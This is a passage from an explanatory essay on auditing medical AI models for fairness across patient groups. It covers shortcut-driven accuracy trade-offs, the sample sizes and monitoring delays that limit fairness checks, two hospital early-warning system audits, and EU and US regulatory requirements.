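Ghassemi's description is stronger than these numbers support. A correlation of −0.3 means that networks with higher accuracy in the original setting tend to do worse on the selected examples, but the best network in the original setting need not be the worst on those examples. The researchers also chose the examples to produce this pattern. The difficulty of the images does not fully explain the negative correlation, because the correlation was close to zero on the images that networks most often got wrong. On randomly chosen images, it was positive, as usual.

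The 75% figure does not measure unfairness, because the selected sets are not demographic groups. But the selected X-rays differed significantly from the full Boston set in patients' sex and race, and networks that did better overall did worse for patients with disease of the lining of the lungs. A hospital could not easily repeat the search, because this requires correct labels from the new setting and hundreds or thousands of trained networks, and a hospital usually has one network and few labels.

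Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, fixed the groups in advance. They trained 500 models on each of several image collections in which, for example, 90% of the training images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group. When they plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the points lay on a curve, which was more pronounced in collections with a shortcut. In some of the collections with a shortcut, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

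Trading minority accuracy for majority accuracy can look like an improvement. Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the training data, and a change in training raises accuracy from 90% to 94% for the majority and lowers it from 70% to 50% for the minority. Average accuracy on data like the training data rises from 88% to 89.6%. In a new setting where the two groups are equally large, it falls from 80% to 72%.

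Developers can sometimes estimate average accuracy in a new setting without labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a method that measures how often pairs of networks give the same answer in each setting. If agreement in one setting follows a line when plotted against agreement in the other, accuracy tends to follow the same line, so developers can use it to estimate accuracy in the new setting. Liang and colleagues found that such methods systematically overestimate accuracy when the training data contain a shortcut, which is when a warning would be most useful.

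Networks that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually more accurate on new data too, but wrong labels can reverse this pattern. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports such a reversal in networks trained on colored digits with a shortcut and some wrong labels. The usual pattern returned when the researchers removed the wrong labels or stopped training before the networks had memorized them. Medical labels often contain errors, so a developer cannot rule out this reversal by checking accuracy on data like the training data.

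### How many patients a fairness check needs

A hospital that already uses a network can compare groups directly, but chance affects the result. If n(a) and n(b) are the numbers of ill patients in two groups, the 95% margin of error for the gap in true positive rates is approximately

1.96 × √[TPR(a) × (1 − TPR(a))/n(a) + TPR(b) × (1 − TPR(b))/n(b)]

With a true positive rate of 0.8 in both groups, this gives:

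| Ill patients, group a | Ill patients, group b | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 11.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |

With 100 ill patients in each group, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a real gap of up to 11 points in either direction. Adding patients from the larger group soon stops helping, because the 100 ill patients from the smaller group alone leave a margin of error of about 8 points.

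Alarms are slow for the same reason. Suppose the network detects 80% of ill patients in one group and 70% in the other. The hospital needs about 290 ill patients from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the smaller group has ten a month, collecting enough data takes 29 months. Testing more often does not solve the problem. If a hospital tests a fair network every month on new patients, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter test would give fewer false alarms but take even longer to detect a real gap.

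Showing that a model is reliable enough for every group can take far more cases. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider models that answer only when their confidence scores are high and leave other cases to a person. The researchers calculate how many answered cases a group needs for an 80% chance of certifying, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the model's answers for that group are wrong.

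| Groups to certify together | True error rate | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

The test calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 10%. For one group, 29 correct answers in a row are enough to pass, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. A model with a true error rate of 5% usually makes a mistake within 29 cases, so it needs a longer record. If the true rate is 9%, it takes thousands of cases to distinguish the model from one at the 10% limit. The certificate is valid only for the population that supplied the cases, so one from the developer's hospital would not cover another hospital.

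### Outcomes that arrive late

A hospital can count the cases a model missed only after it learns who was ill. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* checked for bias in a University of California Davis model that predicted which patients would need emergency care or an unplanned hospital stay within 12 months. The check used patient data up to October 2021 and outcomes up to October 2022. With a delay this long, even a prompt audit describes how the model treated patients a year earlier.

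One response is to monitor the predictions instead of the outcomes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. A recurrent network predicted death within two weeks. Every day, a monitoring program used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the network's outputs for patients from the most recent 14 days with its outputs for earlier patients.

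The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but 14-day comparisons showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Shorter windows can therefore make it possible to detect changes that are lost in a longer average, but they contain fewer patients, which makes it harder to monitor small groups separately.

An alarm of this kind can't show whether a change has left anyone worse off. Subasri and colleagues used outcomes to find out who was affected. When they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, the AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and rose by 0.07 for younger ones. But another measure, which depends more on how many high-risk predictions are correct, fell by 0.26 for the younger patients. Without outcome data, a hospital would have known only that the predictions had shifted.

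The lack of an alarm is not proof of fairness either, as the earlier example of a compound shift showed.

Successful treatment can also distort the recorded outcomes. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups would get worse without treatment, and the network flags 80 in each. Treatment then prevents this for 40 of the flagged patients in group a but only 10 in group b. The records show that 60 patients in group a got worse, of whom the network had flagged 40 (67%), and 90 in group b, of whom it had flagged 70 (78%). The network seems to detect a smaller share of cases in group a, although it flagged 80% of the at-risk patients in both groups and group a benefited more.

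A hospital can avoid this by first running the network silently, recording its predictions for current patients without showing them to staff. The hospital also gets local results before the network can harm anyone, though it still has to wait for the patients' outcomes.

### Groups that the records miss

Medical records rarely identify some groups of patients. English hospitals do not routinely identify or code homelessness, according to *Estimating the scale of hospital admissions for people experiencing homelessness in England*, so they cannot simply compare a network's results for homeless and other patients. Asking patients helps, but screening questionnaires in *Performance of 4 Methods to Assess Health-Related Social Needs* missed about 40% or more of the people with unstable housing or financial strain, although most of those they identified did have the problem.

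Leaving some members out of a group distorts the measured gap less than including people who don't belong to it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ill patients have unstable housing, and a network detects illness in 60% of them and in 80% of the other ill patients.

| Patients recorded as having unstable housing | TPR, recorded group | TPR, everyone else | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 20.0 points |
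| 60 of the 100 | 60.0% | 79.1% | 19.1 points |
| 60 of the 100, and 45 others by mistake | 68.6% | 79.1% | 10.5 points |

In the second row, the measured gap is almost correct, though less precise because the recorded group is smaller. It would be wrong if the network did better or worse for the people the questionnaire missed than for those it recorded. In the third row, only 5% of the other patients are wrongly recorded as members of the group, but they make up almost half of the recorded group, so the measured gap is only slightly more than half the true gap. Substitutes for group membership, such as a patient's neighborhood, can easily cause this problem because many people differ from most of their neighbors.

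### Audits of two hospital warning systems

CHARTwatch is an early-warning system on the general medicine wards of a Toronto hospital. It regularly estimates each patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care, and a high estimate prompts staff to reassess the patient. Its final step is a logistic regression, not a deep network. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that the main evaluation included 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to comparison wards without the alerts.

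In 2025 Colacci and colleagues published an audit of how CHARTwatch performed for different patient groups between late 2020 and mid-2022. Its true positive rate was broadly similar across age, sex, homelessness and type of neighborhood, but it wrongly flagged the oldest patients more often than younger ones. The death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% before the system to 1.6% with it, but the auditors found no statistically significant change within any group.

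Similar results do not rule out a moderate gap. If 2% of a group's patients die, finding 100 deaths takes 5,000 admissions from that group, more than a third of the general medicine admissions in the main evaluation. Transfers to intensive care add cases, but the auditors still had too few to study combinations such as older women or homeless men. They also lacked reliable data on race and language, so they used neighborhood measures instead.

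The largest difference the auditors found was in care, not in predictions. After the system arrived, the share of homeless patients with new orders about resuscitation and other life-sustaining treatment rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. Staff may have started having conversations with homeless patients that they had previously neglected, or they may have become quicker to limit these patients' treatment. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. The auditors had no data on how staff responded to the alerts, and because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

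*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd et al., 2023) audited a commercial model that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted since 2017. Its supplier, Epic, did not report results by race, ethnicity, age or sex, so hospitals had to run their own tests to compare groups. At eight hospitals in the Midwest, measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity.

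Results for small groups can depend on very few people. If an audit included 240 patients from a group and 5% of them deteriorated, the group's true positive rate would depend on 12 people. Audits that leave out patients whose group is unknown may also miss some of the people for whom the model performs worst, as the result for patients who did not disclose their ethnicity suggests.

### What the law requires

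The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems for credit scoring as high-risk, along with those in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. For these systems, Article 10 requires training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. The data must also reflect the geographical and practical setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Providers must check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and under strict conditions they may process sensitive information such as ethnic origin to do so.

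Under the Act, the instructions for use must include the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate (Article 13), and the provider must collect and analyze performance data throughout the system's life (Article 72). A hospital must monitor the system according to the instructions and tell the provider about risks (Article 26). The Act sets no maximum fairness gap and does not generally require each hospital to measure error rates by group among its own patients before using a system.

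Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, these duties apply from August 2, 2026 to uses on the high-risk list, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Providers and hospitals should check the current consolidated text for the dates that apply. The separate Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale.

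American device law has no direct equivalent of Article 10. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a manufacturer's test data when it decides whether to allow a device onto the market. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended data that represent the intended patients, results for relevant groups, and a plan for monitoring performance after sale. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes, which could allow a manufacturer to retrain a network on local data without applying again each time.

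American rules require medical device manufacturers to investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These rules work best for failures that someone notices at the time. A network that misses 30% of ill patients in one group and 20% in another may never produce a case that looks unusual, and the difference becomes visible only when someone compares the groups' miss rates.

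A 2024 federal civil-rights rule required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, starting in May 2025, to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital could overlook a chest X-ray network because its only input is an image, even though the network can detect a patient's sex, age and race from that image. The rule's general ban on discrimination through decision tools covers the network even if the hospital overlooks it.
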